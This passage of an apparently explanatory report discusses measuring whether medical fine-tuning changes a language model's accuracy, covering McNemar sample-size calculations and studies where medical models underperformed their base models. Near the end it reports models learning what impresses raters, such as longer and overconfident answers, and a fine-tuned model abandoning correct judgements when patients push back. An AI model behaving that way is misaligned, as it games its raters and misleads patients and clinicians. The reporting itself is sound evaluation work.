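| Stanford | 0.362 | 0.282 | 0.346 |
| NIH | 0.243 | 0.299 | 0.243 |

These are F1 scores averaged over the conditions. Reinforcement learning mostly undid what imitation had changed, and the final model was no better than the starting model on either set. The two models tied on the NIH set, but their scores on individual conditions differed widely. The score for an enlarged heart fell from 0.48 to 0.31, while the score for a collapsed lung rose from 0 to 0.32.

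Comparing a medical model with an unrelated general one gives even weaker evidence of the training's effect because, as *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out, such models also differ in architecture, scale and overall ability.

### How many cases

Suppose training turns 6% of the model's answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, for a net loss of 2 points. The other 90% of the answers can't show which version is better, a point that *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes about comparisons of video models. The usual test for two models on the same questions, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), is McNemar's, which counts only the changes. If $b$ answers became wrong and $c$ became right, the difference is significant at the 5% level when

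$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} > 3.84.$$

Let $p$ be the share of answers that change between right and wrong, and $d$ the difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p} + 0.84\sqrt{p-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

cases. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi. With $p = 0.10$ and $d = 0.02$, it gives

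$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.10} + 0.84\sqrt{0.0996}\right)^2}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}960.$$

In a sample of that size, about 118 answers would become wrong and 78 would become right. With 500 cases, the developer would have about a 29% chance of detecting the loss. With the 1,273 test questions in MedQA, the developer would still miss it almost four times in ten. If training changed fewer answers, with 3% becoming wrong and 1% becoming right, about 780 cases would be enough to detect the same 2-point loss. If the developer tested the two versions on different questions, each version would need about 3,840 cases.

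The panel doesn't have to set a reference standard for all 1,960 questions. On yes-or-no questions, two versions of the model that give the same answer are both right or both wrong. The developer can therefore run both versions on every question and send the panel only the 196 or so on which they differ. This measures the change in accuracy but not the accuracy itself, and the panel will have to settle some new differences for each new version.

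A non-significant result doesn't show that training was harmless. If 100 answers became wrong and 90 became right, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.9. The version of the test also matters a little. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional and continuity-corrected versions have considerably less power than the plain version above.

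Models may answer the same question differently on different attempts. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. This helps when questions are scarce, as they are for rare diseases.

Large losses on one type of question are much easier to detect. If 25% of the answers on a type become wrong and 5% become right, 57 cases are enough. But if nothing has changed, a developer who tests twenty types still has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A surprising loss on one type is therefore a reason to test more cases of that type before acting.

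### Medical training that lowered accuracy

Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 compare medical models with the general models that their developers started from. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, tested what models can do with a patient's recorded vital signs. A program computed the correct answers, so no physician's opinion affected the scores. The table shows the results when the models received the records as structured data:

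| Task | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Llama 3.1 | HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value | 100.0% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 97.1% |
| Calculate | 79.2% | 71.3% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| Find when a value peaked or crossed a limit | 63.5% | 1.6% | 18.4% | 49.6% |
| Count the records that meet a condition | 41.8% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 35.3% |

MedGemma, which Google built on Gemma 3, did worse than Gemma on all four tasks. The 1.6% may partly reflect formatting, because the answer had to be a date and time in one exact form. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model based on Llama 3.1, improved a lot on the last two tasks. Nguyen and colleagues credit its training on worked reasoning. It also started from a weaker model, but that can't fully explain the improvement, because Meditron3, another medical model based on Llama 3.1, fell from 60.8% to 43.3% on calculation.

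Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that a model can improve on exams but get worse at other tasks. MedGemma's average on eight sets of mostly exam-style questions was 17% higher than Gemma's. On tasks from real hospital records, such as choosing the medicine missing from a patient's prescriptions, it was 27% lower. The starting model also mattered here. The version of HuatuoGPT-o1 based on Llama 3.1 scored 31% above its starting model on the hospital tasks. Qwen 2.5 was much better at these tasks to begin with, and the version based on it gained only 1.5%.

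The hospital tasks count whatever the patient's physicians did as the right answer, so a model would lose points for leaving out an unnecessary drug that they prescribed. MedGemma's drop in score therefore means it agreed less with the physicians. It probably also became less accurate, but the drop doesn't prove that.

In *Med-CMR* (2025), a test that combines medical images with clinical reasoning, every medically fine-tuned model did worse than its general counterpart on multiple-choice questions. The gap was smaller on open questions, and some medical models did better.

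Fine-tuning often helps, though. *Tug of Watts* (2026) found improvements in most of its comparisons on standard medical tests. The average score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 74.7% to 81.0%.

The losses in these studies show that medical training can make a model worse at medical tasks, but not how much harm experts' mistakes do. The training data for current medical models comes largely from exams or from other models, according to Ren and colleagues. The studies also didn't include a second training run with corrected labels.

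### Signs of trouble and what to do about them

The most direct warning is that the model agrees with the experts more and more often while its accuracy stays flat. The cases where they used to disagree can show why. If the model has adopted many of the experts' corrections and many of their mistakes, the two are cancelling out. The developer can then retrain the starting model with less weight on the types of question that the experts often get wrong. If the model has adopted few of either, it may have learned the experts' style instead.

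Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues trained a model on preference pairs in which a reference answer was always the preferred one. The references tended to be shorter and more structured than the model's own answers. The model learned to match their length and got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but its medical accuracy stalled, and more pairs of the same kind would not have fixed that.

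The remedy was to take the model's own answer and change only the phrase that was medically wrong, such as "left lung" for "right lung". Training then rewarded only the words that differed. With some other changes to the method, this raised two models' average scores 5.3 and 4.7 points above those from ordinary preference training. A developer could build similar pairs of answers from experts' feedback if the experts marked which claim was wrong.

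If the model gets worse on only one type of question, that suggests the experts share an error, and the model's new wrong answers can help confirm it. If the model now recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban for everyone over 80, and most of the physicians' labels contain the same error, those labels are the likely source. The developer should remove that class of questions from the training data, send it to a panel for adjudication and retrain from the starting model. If the new mistakes don't match anyone's labels, a panel would probably waste time, and it would be better to check the training settings.

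Longer or more confident answers suggest that the model is learning what impresses raters, since physicians often prefer detail. The developer can easily measure both changes by recording the typical length of an answer and the share of wrong answers that express no doubt. If that share rises, mistakes have become harder for users to notice, even if there are no more of them. Going back to an earlier saved version may be enough to undo the damage, because it tends to grow with further optimisation.

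A model can also become too easy to talk out of a correct answer. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave models cases in which the patient contradicted the clinical evidence, for instance by denying drinking when blood tests pointed to alcohol. A small Qwen model abandoned 27% of its correct judgements, while a medically fine-tuned version abandoned 50% (14 of 28). With only 40 cases, the difference could be due to chance, but ordinary test questions would not have revealed it.

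If accuracy falls across most types and the cause isn't clear, the safest choice is to keep using the starting model while looking for it. Further training on correct labels might repair the losses seen in the test, but it could leave others that the test cases didn't cover. Retraining from the starting model avoids that problem but requires another run. The new version then needs some new test cases, because after a developer has changed the training several times to improve one test score, that score may overstate the model's accuracy.
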